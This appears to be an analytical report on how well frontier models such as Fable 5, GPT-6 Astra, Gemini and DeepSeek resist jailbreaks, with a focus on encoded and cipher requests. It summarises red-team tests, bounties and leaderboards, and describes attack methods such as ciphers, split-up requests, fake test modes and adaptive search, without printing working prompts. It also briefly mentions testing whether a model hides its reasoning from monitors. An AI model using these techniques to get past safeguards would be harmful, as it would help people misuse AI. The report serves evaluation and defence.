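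With their default safeguards, Opus 4.7 completed 73% of the tasks under this attack and Opus 4.8 completed 57%. Fable 5 completed 5%. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, but it is still trying to reduce the figure.

The drop from 57% to 5% is better evidence than the bounties' near-zero success rates, because the same attacker was tested against models with different safeguards. An attack that breaks Opus 4.8 more than half the time clearly isn't weak. But the attacker was a weaker model than Fable 5, so it may miss codes that a stronger model would find, or make more mistakes when using them. Mythos 5, which Anthropic already runs without the cyber safeguards, would be a stronger attacker.

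### The outside firms

Anthropic also gave example tasks to several outside firms, which mostly tested the modified Opus 4.8.

Trajectory Labs got the furthest. It found one strategy that, with a custom harness and many tries, made the model exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. The firm had developed the strategy on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but these didn't work on other tasks.

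Trajectory Labs then spent about five more days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which AISI published in February 2026. The firm got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This result is more informative than another few thousand bounty attempts would have been, because the method had already beaten strong defences.

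10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying established jailbreaks on a ransomware task, without success. It found that the classifiers reacted both to risky keywords and to the pattern of an attack once enough pieces had appeared together. This is encouraging for defending against attacks that split up a request, but it's less clear that it helps against a cipher, which can hide the pattern along with the words.

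ALICE, another testing firm, found that the safeguards were inconsistent about borderline requests but couldn't get the model to complete any of the tasks.

Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested the launch version of Fable 5 with 30 public jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests made in a single message, with or without a jailbreak. These requests covered planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection. The partner called Fable 5's safeguards the most robust of any it had tested.

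A score of zero on public jailbreaks is the least a company should expect, because its developers can look them up and train against them. After release, 0DIN, an AI security group that keeps its own catalogue of jailbreaks, found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though it had to stop testing Fable 5 early. Both results can be right, because the partner tested only cyber requests, and 0DIN may have used less familiar attacks or asked about subjects that Fable 5's extra safeguards don't cover.

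### AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5

AISI tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and chose its own methods. It combined manual and automated jailbreaking with testing by cybersecurity experts. Anthropic published AISI's interim findings.

Within a few hours, AISI's red-teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single-turn questions about offensive cyber work, including finding and exploiting software flaws. With about two more days of testing, they partly extended it to agentic work, in which the model acts through a series of tool calls. The model sometimes completed several malicious steps but didn't reliably finish long tasks, and AISI was still modifying the jailbreak when Fable 5 launched.

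Anthropic's "no universal jailbreak" statement was about the public bounty, whose participants had different skills and tools from AISI's team, so AISI's finding need not contradict it. The standard of success also differed. Anthropic's tasks require the model to carry out an attack, whereas AISI's jailbreak worked mainly on single questions. It might have met Cunningham and colleagues' looser threshold of working on a majority of questions, but AISI didn't say what share it worked on.

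Long tasks are harder to jailbreak partly because the attacker has to get past the safeguards many times. If a jailbreak gets each step through 90% of the time and the steps are independent, a 30-step task succeeds only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Real steps aren't independent. The classifier can use information from earlier steps, which hurts the attacker, but an attacker who can rewind gets several chances at each step.

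Anthropic wanted the classifiers to withstand several days of expert attack. By that measure they did fairly well on complete tasks and badly on single questions. A beginner probably can't turn a few answers into a working attack, but an experienced attacker may need help with only one difficult step.

AISI warned against using its times to rank Fable 5 against other models. It had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks, so it spent part of the two days building the test. The results were interim, and as of November 23, 2026, AISI's red-team blog listed no post with final results.

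### AISI's work on GPT-5.5 and earlier models

In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in agentic settings with many turns.

OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify that the final ones worked because the version OpenAI gave it to check had a configuration problem. OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red-teamers, and it reports that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from those campaigns. That's somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't replace a retest by AISI, which was best placed to see whether a small change would make its own jailbreak work again. This is a particular risk when the jailbreak is an encoding, because a fix that detects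 one code may miss a slight variation.

AISI's longer record shows that finding jailbreaks has become harder, at least for some models. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by AISI in 2025, reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested. But one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release from December 2025, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. Davies gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

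The 40-fold figure is for universal jailbreaks in general, not encodings specifically, and it compares only two models. It also covers only biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies reports that breaking safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI measured whether the models complied with harmful requests, which it says may not indicate risk because the answers could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

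So a model can be well protected against biological misuse and still be easy to jailbreak on other subjects. Davies also found that models' scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks. He attributes the improvement in resistance to engineering effort rather than to more capable models.

The six hours for GPT-5.5 and seven hours for the 2025 model can't be compared to judge progress, because the targets were in different domains and AISI's team had gained experience and developed new attack techniques in the meantime.

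### OpenAI's fixed test for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tests the model first by itself, then with its other safeguards. For the first kind of test, it made a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models such as GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, wrote the prompts when OpenAI told them to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

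| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 (3.6–8.1) | 97.3 (95.6–98.7) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 (7.4–13.5) | 98.2 (96.8–99.5) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 (17.6–25.7) | 94.7 (92.5–96.8) |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 (43.2–53.3) | 98.3 (96.9–99.5) |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 (53.9–64.1) | 91.5 (88.4–94.4) |

The differences are much too large to be chance, but the way OpenAI built the test exaggerates them. Two equally robust models might each refuse 90% of attacks but fail on unrelated ones. If a tester kept only the attacks that beat the older model, the older model would score 0% on the resulting test and the newer one would score about 90%. OpenAI's selection wasn't that extreme, since Sol refused most of the cyber prompts. OpenAI says the earlier models' low scores are expected and don't represent performance on real traffic.

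Astra's own scores are more useful than the gap. Its 8.5% failure rate on cyber prompts that attackers designed for other models is still fairly high for a model working alone.

OpenAI also tried to check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise its training attacks. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. This is a good precaution, but for encodings it would be better to hold back whole families of ciphers from training, because two different attackers can easily use the same cipher. The published scores combine both halves, so they don't show whether Astra did worse on the unfamiliar attacker.

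### Attacks that respond to the model

A second test of the model alone used adaptive attackers, which could question it over several turns. OpenAI gave each attacker *n* attempts, and the model passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of them. A model that resists each attempt 99% of the time would pass a test of 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. Astra again did better than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

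OpenAI then tested Astra together with its safeguards. It reran known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. It checked whether a jailbreak gave real help with ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working exploits. Neither the known cyber jailbreaks nor their variations produced qualifying exploits, but the search found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and says it is still testing whether the protections hold up against adapted attacks.

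This is roughly the expected result if static tests are easier to pass than adaptive ones. It also means a report limited to regression tests would have made Astra look better than it was.

Much of OpenAI's internal team could see the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and the internal policies that the safeguards enforce, neither of which an outside attacker sees. This access is especially useful for testing encoded requests, because it may show whether the model decoded a request and refused it or never understood it.

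The searches use a lot of computing power. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one chip for about 80 years. For Astra, it reports about 200,000 hours for one part of the search, counting only the time spent running the target model. The two figures cover different things, so the lower one doesn't mean that OpenAI tested Astra less. Neither figure is much help in judging safety without the number and severity of the jailbreaks found.

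Four private red-teaming firms also tested Astra. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which makes it much easier to find weak points. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for both unlocking forbidden behaviour and leaving the model capable. Those criteria are sensible, but they can exclude a cipher that makes the current model less capable and wouldn't do the same to its successor, so OpenAI should record these cases.

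### GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini

Testing each layer separately can reveal a weakness that the complete system hides. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. The biosecurity organisation got access to the model on October 26, three weeks before the public release on November 17. OpenAI supplied several versions with different safeguards.

With all safeguards on, the model refused every request in a set about evading biological screening. But when OpenAI turned off the separate classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused these requests. Earlier models had refused more often in the same kind of test. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

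SecureBio's finding shows why encodings call for this kind of test, although the finding wasn't about encodings. If an encoded request had got past the classifiers, the early version would have had little refusal training to stop it. Testing the complete system with plain requests would not have revealed this weakness.

SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, OpenAI provided updated launch candidates on November 6, and SecureBio sent its final report on November 13, four days before the release. If a serious problem had turned up only at the end, OpenAI would have had very little time to fix it.

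Google DeepMind has agreed to government testing by CAISI, and an outside comparison gives some indication of how well Google's released model Gemini 3.1 Pro resists jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

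FAR.AI's test covers jailbreaks in general and took place after release, so it can't show how Google tests for encodings. But the cost of finding a jailbreak is a better measure than the success rate per attempt, because an adaptive attacker may fail a thousand times before finding a code that works, and that cost can include every failure.

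## How well do encoded requests work against released models?

Well-known encodings almost never work on their own against the best-defended models. There is much less evidence about new encodings, or about attackers who change an encoding after a refusal. Some other released models are so vulnerable to simpler jailbreaks that an attacker hardly needs an encoding.

### Known encodings against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

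The most useful figures come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. Franco started with 7,826 harmful intents (things a misuser might ask for) in ten categories, including privacy, hate speech, cybersecurity and child safety. Software then tried four families of attack on the models through their ordinary programming interface.

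Tree search and iterative refinement are both adaptive. In tree search, an attacker model writes several prompts, scores the replies and develops the most promising ones further. In iterative refinement, it reads each refusal and rewrites its prompt to get past it. In the persuasion family, the attacker model reframes the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, and does not use the target's reply. The static family consists of six fixed transformations of the request.

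A quick scorer passed apparent successes to the panel of five judge models, each from a different company. Requiring at least four to agree is strict, partly because one judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of the replies harmful, while the others each rated 58% to 67% harmful. Most confirmed jailbreaks therefore needed all four of the other judges to agree.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
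|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tree search | 667 of 7,826 (8.52%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.02%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.75%) |
| Iterative refinement (partial runs) | 333 of 4,346 (7.66%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.70%) | not run |
| Persuasion | 235 of 7,826 (3.00%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.42%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.63%) |
| Static | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |

In cybersecurity, where Fable 5 has extra safeguards, the static family succeeded 21 times on Opus 4.8 and never on Fable 5. Tree search succeeded 83 times on Opus 4.8 and 4 times on Fable 5.

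Franco concludes that "obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack against frontier models". Tests of six fixed transformations on two models from one company are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

### What the static result supports

Only two of the six static transformations are encodings. The others split the request into pieces, add examples of compliance, use role-play or present the request as an encyclopedia article. Franco gives no separate figure for the encodings, but the totals allow an upper bound. There were six times as many static attempts (46,956) as intents (7,826), so each transformation apparently got one try per intent, or 15,652 encoded attempts on each model. Even if every static success came from an encoding, the encodings' success rate would be only 0.51% on Opus 4.8 and 0.11% on Fable 5. These two encodings therefore seem nearly useless by themselves.

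The table's comparison favors tree search because one tree-search attempt can involve many prompts, while one static attempt is a single transformed request. Counting intents is fairer. With six static attempts per intent, the 80 successes on Opus 4.8 cover at most 80 intents, or 1.0% of the total, while tree search succeeded on 8.5%. Tree search's advantage is still large by this measure, but it falls from about fiftyfold to at least eightfold.

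Learning from refusals may explain only part of that advantage. Tree search had 477 apparent successes against Fable 5 before the judges' review, and 247 of them came at the first step, when the attacker model had had little or no chance to learn. Writing several prompts for the particular request and keeping the best also seems to matter. A fixed cipher gets neither benefit. An attacker model could choose an encoding to suit the request and replace it after a refusal, but the study did not test this separately.

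The judges also saw only what the scorer had flagged. If a model replied in cipher and the scorer couldn't read it, the judges would never have seen the success. Franco therefore describes all the rates as lower bounds. It's unclear how often this happened, if at all, though Franco had people check a sample of the static results. On the other hand, a company that builds a product on one of these models may add its own filters and monitoring, which the tests didn't include.

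Some of Fable 5's good results come from not answering. It returned an empty reply to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded about equally often on the two models (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco takes this to mean that Fable 5 is more reluctant to engage, not more resistant once it does. An empty reply prevents misuse as well as a refusal does, so the distinction matters more to people with harmless requests, who may also get empty replies.

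Franco never ran the static family on Fable 5.1, so the static result can't be assumed to hold for that model. A newer model may also be less robust, as one-shot persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model for the later tests, which makes the size of the increase uncertain, but considers the increase itself real.

### New and tailored encodings

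Encodings succeed more often when they are less predictable. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, encodings that follow a fixed rule succeeded 11.0% of the time, barely more than the 10.0% for plain requests. Encodings that a language model produced averaged 46.3%. The two averages cover different numbers of models, four and eight, so the gap is approximate.

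GPT-5 resisted better than most models in that test. It answered 2.5% of the plain requests and between 13% and 32% of those that a language model had encoded. OpenAI has since replaced it with much better-defended models, so these rates are a poor guide to how Astra or Fable 5 would perform. A language model that restates a request in mathematical terms may reword it as well, so some of these attacks belong to the broader category of obfuscation attacks.

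*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that cipher attacks still work through the ordinary interfaces of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5. These examples prove that the attacks are possible but don't show how often they work. Sonnet 4.5 also predates the much stricter safeguards that Anthropic built for Fable 5.

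Ciphers are also common in the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected, some of which combine several techniques. This is consistent with Franco's results if an encoding that fails alone can still help as part of a larger attack. For example, the cipher can hide the content from a classifier while another technique persuades the model to answer.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, from July 2026, used layered attacks of this kind. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a kit of 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 17 transform the request by encoding it, translating it or turning it into another medium such as an image. Each attack combined a core strategy with optional extras and at most one transformation, because stacking transformations tends to produce prompts that models can't read.

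The researchers generated 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each domain (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats). They tested those that worked on at least half of these requests on 24 more, and those that passed that stage on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

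| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert did far better than chance with half as many combinations. But the expert's attacks mostly succeeded in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

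*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, describes Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as breaking for under $300 each. That figure is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, but an attacker needs only one, and many of those found may be minor variants of each other. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in a given domain. In the domains where random search found any, the estimates were $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's are above the announced $300 but still cheap.

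The $14,000 figure is a lower bound, calculated in the same way as for the zero successes in Anthropic's private bounty. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, and finding one at that rate would cost about $14,000. The estimate applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software and searches in the same way, not to every method of breaking Fable 5. Before launch, AISI's testers had needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions.

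Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but the automated scoring may be partly responsible. People who checked a sample of 600 replies found that the scoring had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. The bar can still be cleared, as the expert's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

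Missed jailbreaks are less likely to explain the zeros on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The people who checked the sample read 100 replies from each of two earlier models by the same companies, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and confirmed no jailbreaks.

The leaderboard doesn't report results for encodings separately. FAR.AI sensibly withheld details of the successful jailbreaks from the public version, so readers can't tell how many used a cipher. Many of the random combinations probably included an encoding, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed a harder test than Franco's static family, in which each transformation was used alone. But the test used only static attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search for a jailbreak by querying the target repeatedly, because these cost too much to run at that scale, though they acknowledge that such methods can work better against the most robust models.

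The tests also covered only text replies, not actions. The scoring measured whether a reply was detailed and relevant but not whether it was accurate, so some jailbreaks could have produced confident but wrong answers. That could not explain a difference as large as the one between 385 universal jailbreaks and none.

In August, a second leaderboard, from the security company F5 (2026), also ranked Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. This agreement makes it less likely that FAR.AI's ranking merely reflects the particular kit it used.

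### DeepSeek and simpler jailbreaks

An attacker who can choose between models may not need an encoding. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for FAR.AI in May. The model refused every harmful request in plain form, but jailbreaks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

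None of the three jailbreaks used an encoding. One pretended that the model was in a special test mode, one invented an authorised user, and one supplied the beginning of the model's reply. They took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours. The quickest, a public jailbreak for an older DeepSeek model, worked without any changes.

Struppek and colleagues found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so an attacker using it would gain little from a cipher.

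This also limits what a company can achieve by blocking encodings in its own model. Someone whose cipher fails on Fable 5 can take the request to DeepSeek, which is less capable but may be good enough for many harmful tasks. Developers can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on those copies keeps working.

### Gray Swan's figures for newer models

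FAR.AI's July results predate the models that OpenAI and Google released in November, but Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes those models. It reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, made in one message or several, gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

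If attempts were independent, which they rarely are, someone seeking chemical-weapons help would have a 50% chance of succeeding within about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon. These figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's, because a jailbreak that works on one request may not be universal.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models, and it uses attacks from them in its tests. In the November 2026 competition, which covered 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants could presumably have used ciphers, but the headline rates pool all kinds of jailbreak, so the tracker, like FAR.AI's leaderboard, doesn't show how well encodings work.

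### The disputed jailbreak of Fable 5

Shortly after Fable 5 launched in June 2026, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny reported using several AI agents to get useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots as evidence. Botcrawl, a much weaker source, says the tactics included altered text, long setups and harmless-looking questions whose answers could be pieced together.

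Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Anthropic examined the examples and found that some of the replies hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent use more widely and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

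Part of this dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. Under NIST's definition, getting past a model's refusals is enough. Anthropic's spokesperson used a stricter definition, which required getting past the core safeguards and obtaining meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny could have met the first definition without coming close to meeting the second.

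The facts are harder to settle from outside. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the claim days after a launch, but it could also check which model produced each reply, which outsiders can't establish from screenshots alone. Botcrawl describes screenshots in which the system had switched away from Fable 5 after detecting a sensitive topic. The fallback to Opus 4.8 is supposed to work this way, and it may explain why some replies came from another model.

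The episode is poor evidence of whether encodings work. Even if Pliny did get dangerous help from Fable 5, altered text was at most one of several tactics in the attack, and nobody has published a test of altered text without the others.

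## What do companies publish about encoded attacks, and what must they publish?

A system card is the natural place to report how well ciphers work against a model. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published cards two days apart, for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Neither company's main jailbreak results include a separate success rate for encodings. OpenAI's card reports how often Astra refused jailbreaks about biology, but not how often it refused requests in cipher. The EU, California and New York don't require companies to publish a success rate for encodings, although a regulator may see it under the EU's code of practice.

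### Two system cards from September 2026

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic announced its own in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The September cards still make a fair comparison because they were published so close together.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Encodings named in the main jailbreak results? | No, but the card describes split-up tasks | No |
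| Separate success rate for encodings? | No | No |
| Outside testers | Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan | Four private firms |
| Effort | 74 hours and 6,500 requests (Trajectory Labs); 6,700 prompts (10a Labs) | About 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of an automated search |
| Successful attacks admitted? | Yes, with a dispute about whether they count | Yes |
| Version tested | The final model, unless stated otherwise | The model alone, then with its safeguards |

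The Fable 5.1 card fixes a weakness in Anthropic's June reporting, which was that many of the testers for Fable 5 had attacked a modified Opus 4.8 instead. For the new card, the outside firms attacked Fable 5.1 itself. However, AISI, which had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours, isn't among the testers listed in its robustness chapter.

The most informative passage is about Trajectory Labs, which reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and rejected one because the model had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests to Fable 5.1 that each looked defensive or educational. None of these requests stated the overall goal, and the safeguards blocked requests that did. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only because a second, weaker model supplied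 the critical steps.

These split-up tasks are the closest the card comes to a result for obfuscation attacks. Anthropic argues that its policy permitted each request, and says it expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided. It could easily test this by giving those models the same tasks without Fable 5.1, but it presents the claim only as an expectation. If that expectation is wrong, Fable 5.1 gave the attackers real help.

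Anthropic also changed its automated attack test. It removed two tasks, added seven, improved the grading, ran the test eight times per model, and reran it on older models. The new scores aren't comparable with the 5% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 in June, so the rerun was needed to compare Fable 5.1 with older models. On the new version, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

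OpenAI gives refusal rates with confidence intervals for each subject, which Anthropic's chapter mostly doesn't do. OpenAI also keeps a change log at the top of the card. On September 22, for example, it revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had misconfigured the test. A similar mistake could distort a jailbreak test just as easily, and a log lets readers see when a figure has changed.

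The Astra card does discuss one kind of hidden text. OpenAI looked for signs that the model uses ordinary-looking sentences to conceal its reasoning from the company's monitors, and found none. That test does not cover whether a user can hide a request from the safeguards.

OpenAI's short *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol and mentions "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", but it gives no success rates. Those are in the full card.

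### Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

The documents Google publishes vary widely in length from model to model. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on safeguards during use, monitoring after launch and independent outside testing. The report groups misuse risks by subject, such as biological and chemical weapons or cybersecurity, much as OpenAI does.

Google publishes shorter cards for its smaller models. In the one for Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind lists jailbreaks under known limitations. It says it is "continually working to improve jailbreak resistance" and has recently strengthened its mitigations, then refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more. This acknowledges a weakness, but it doesn't show how much resistance improved or whether Google tested any ciphers.

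Companies' reliance on earlier cards is an old complaint. In 2025, Fortune reported that Google planned to release a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that a version tuned for a use such as coding can behave quite differently from the base model. Jailbreaks are a good reason to take this objection seriously, because an update can make a model easier to persuade or better at reading ciphers.

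It can be hard to tell whether a company tested the version it released. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) discloses that all its evaluations used a "near-final release checkpoint". The difference probably has little effect on most measurements, but it might affect jailbreak results, because a late update can change how often a model refuses, as one did for GPT-6.2 Astra during SecureBio's testing.

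xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats malicious use as one of two main risks, the other being loss of control. It also assesses what the model can do in weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. The card dates from April, though, so it isn't evidence about Grok 4.5, which FAR.AI tested in July.

Fortune reported in 2025 that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which critics had called meager, and that AI safety experts also criticised Meta's card. Llama 4 is now too old for its card to be a guide to how Meta tests its current models.

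The alarming jailbreak figures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro came from FAR.AI, not from DeepSeek. Outside testing is a better substitute for a system card when the weights are public, because anyone can download the exact model that FAR.AI attacked, repeat the test and add more ciphers. They can't test the filters on DeepSeek's website this way, but an attacker who has the weights doesn't face those filters.

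Outsiders can attack a closed model through its public service, but only the company knows what changed between the tested version and the one it sells. The company can also block testers who send too many harmful requests. So closed developers' own reports matter more, and it's reasonable to ask more of them.

### Hours of testing are not a success rate

Companies often describe their testing by how long it took. Hours measure effort, so a company could report "thousands of hours of red-teaming" whether the testers found no jailbreaks or 200. The figure is informative if the company also reports what the testers achieved, how skilled they were and what tools they had.

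Some other published figures also don't measure how many attacks get through. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Customers need this figure to judge how often the filters may interrupt their work.

Anthropic has a decent reply to the complaint about hours, because the Fable 5 card also gives the number of attempts and successes in the public bounty. Readers can use these counts to calculate a success rate and debate what it means.

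But the counts combine every technique. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 of the bounty's 100,000 attempts used a cipher and none worked. By the same calculation as for the private bounty, the 95% upper bound on the success rate for ciphers would be about 0.1% per attempt. If only 30 attempts used a cipher, the bound would be 9.5%. Publishing the number of encoded attempts would show which case applies, and I can't see how it would help an attacker.

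The success rate also depends on the unit counted. Trajectory Labs had ten disputed breaks in more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1, or about 0.15%, but each break took many requests, so this understates how often an attack worked. The breaks should be compared with the number of sessions, which Anthropic doesn't give in that passage. Gray Swan's results in the same card are clearer. Its automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones (questions with both legitimate and harmful uses), and got useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones. Zero out of 100 gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate for that attacker and similar harmful questions.

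A jailbreak number is also hard to interpret if the company hasn't said what number would worry it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, where the scores rise with each model and Anthropic then decides they aren't yet high enough to cause concern.

Anthropic has a threshold of sorts, "critical severity", and in the cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 it reports no evidence of a jailbreak that reaches it. It rates severity by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. Its example of a critical jailbreak is severe on all four.

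That bar is high enough that a serious jailbreak can fall short of it. Anthropic says that Fable 5 has had no critical jailbreak either, even though AISI got it to answer questions about offensive hacking. Both can be true, but a customer who reads only Anthropic's statement might not guess that AISI had succeeded.

Encoding-based jailbreaks are hard to rate on this scale. A working cipher could apply to many tasks and take little effort to reuse, so its severity may depend mainly on whether attackers know about it. If so, publishing the cipher would make the jailbreak more severe.

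### Why companies withhold details

The case for secrecy is stronger for encodings than for many other jailbreaks, because an attacker can reuse a published cipher without adapting it. Even a vague hint can save an attacker much of the search, which takes a lot of work against the best-defended models. Some danger remains after a fix, because a variation on the cipher may get past it, and the original may still work on another company's model.

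The argument against vague disclosure is that outsiders can't check it. If a company reports only that it has "strengthened protections against obfuscation", other developers don't know what to test on their own models, and customers can't tell whether the fix covers one cipher or hundreds. The company also has an interest in leaving out embarrassing results, and readers can't tell whether it withheld details for that reason or out of caution.

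Researchers have published papers on cipher attacks since 2023, so a company gives away almost nothing by disclosing that it tested the common ones and how often they worked. The argument for secrecy applies mainly to new codes and to the exact form of an attack that still works.

Companies can therefore publish the class of attack, the effort it took, the result and the fix, and leave out the prompt. Anthropic's account of the split-up tasks comes close to this. An equivalent report for encodings might look like this invented example:

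> Two experts spent 60 hours testing encoded requests. One previously unpublished code got harmful answers to 9 of 40 test questions. After we retrained the input classifier, the same code got none, and 50 variations of it got one harmful answer in total.

Readers learn from this disclosure how hard the encoding was to find, how much it unlocked, and that the fix blocks most variations, while attackers learn only that some encoding once worked, which they would assume anyway. The remaining failure is worth including because it shows that the company tested the fix against more than the original encoding.

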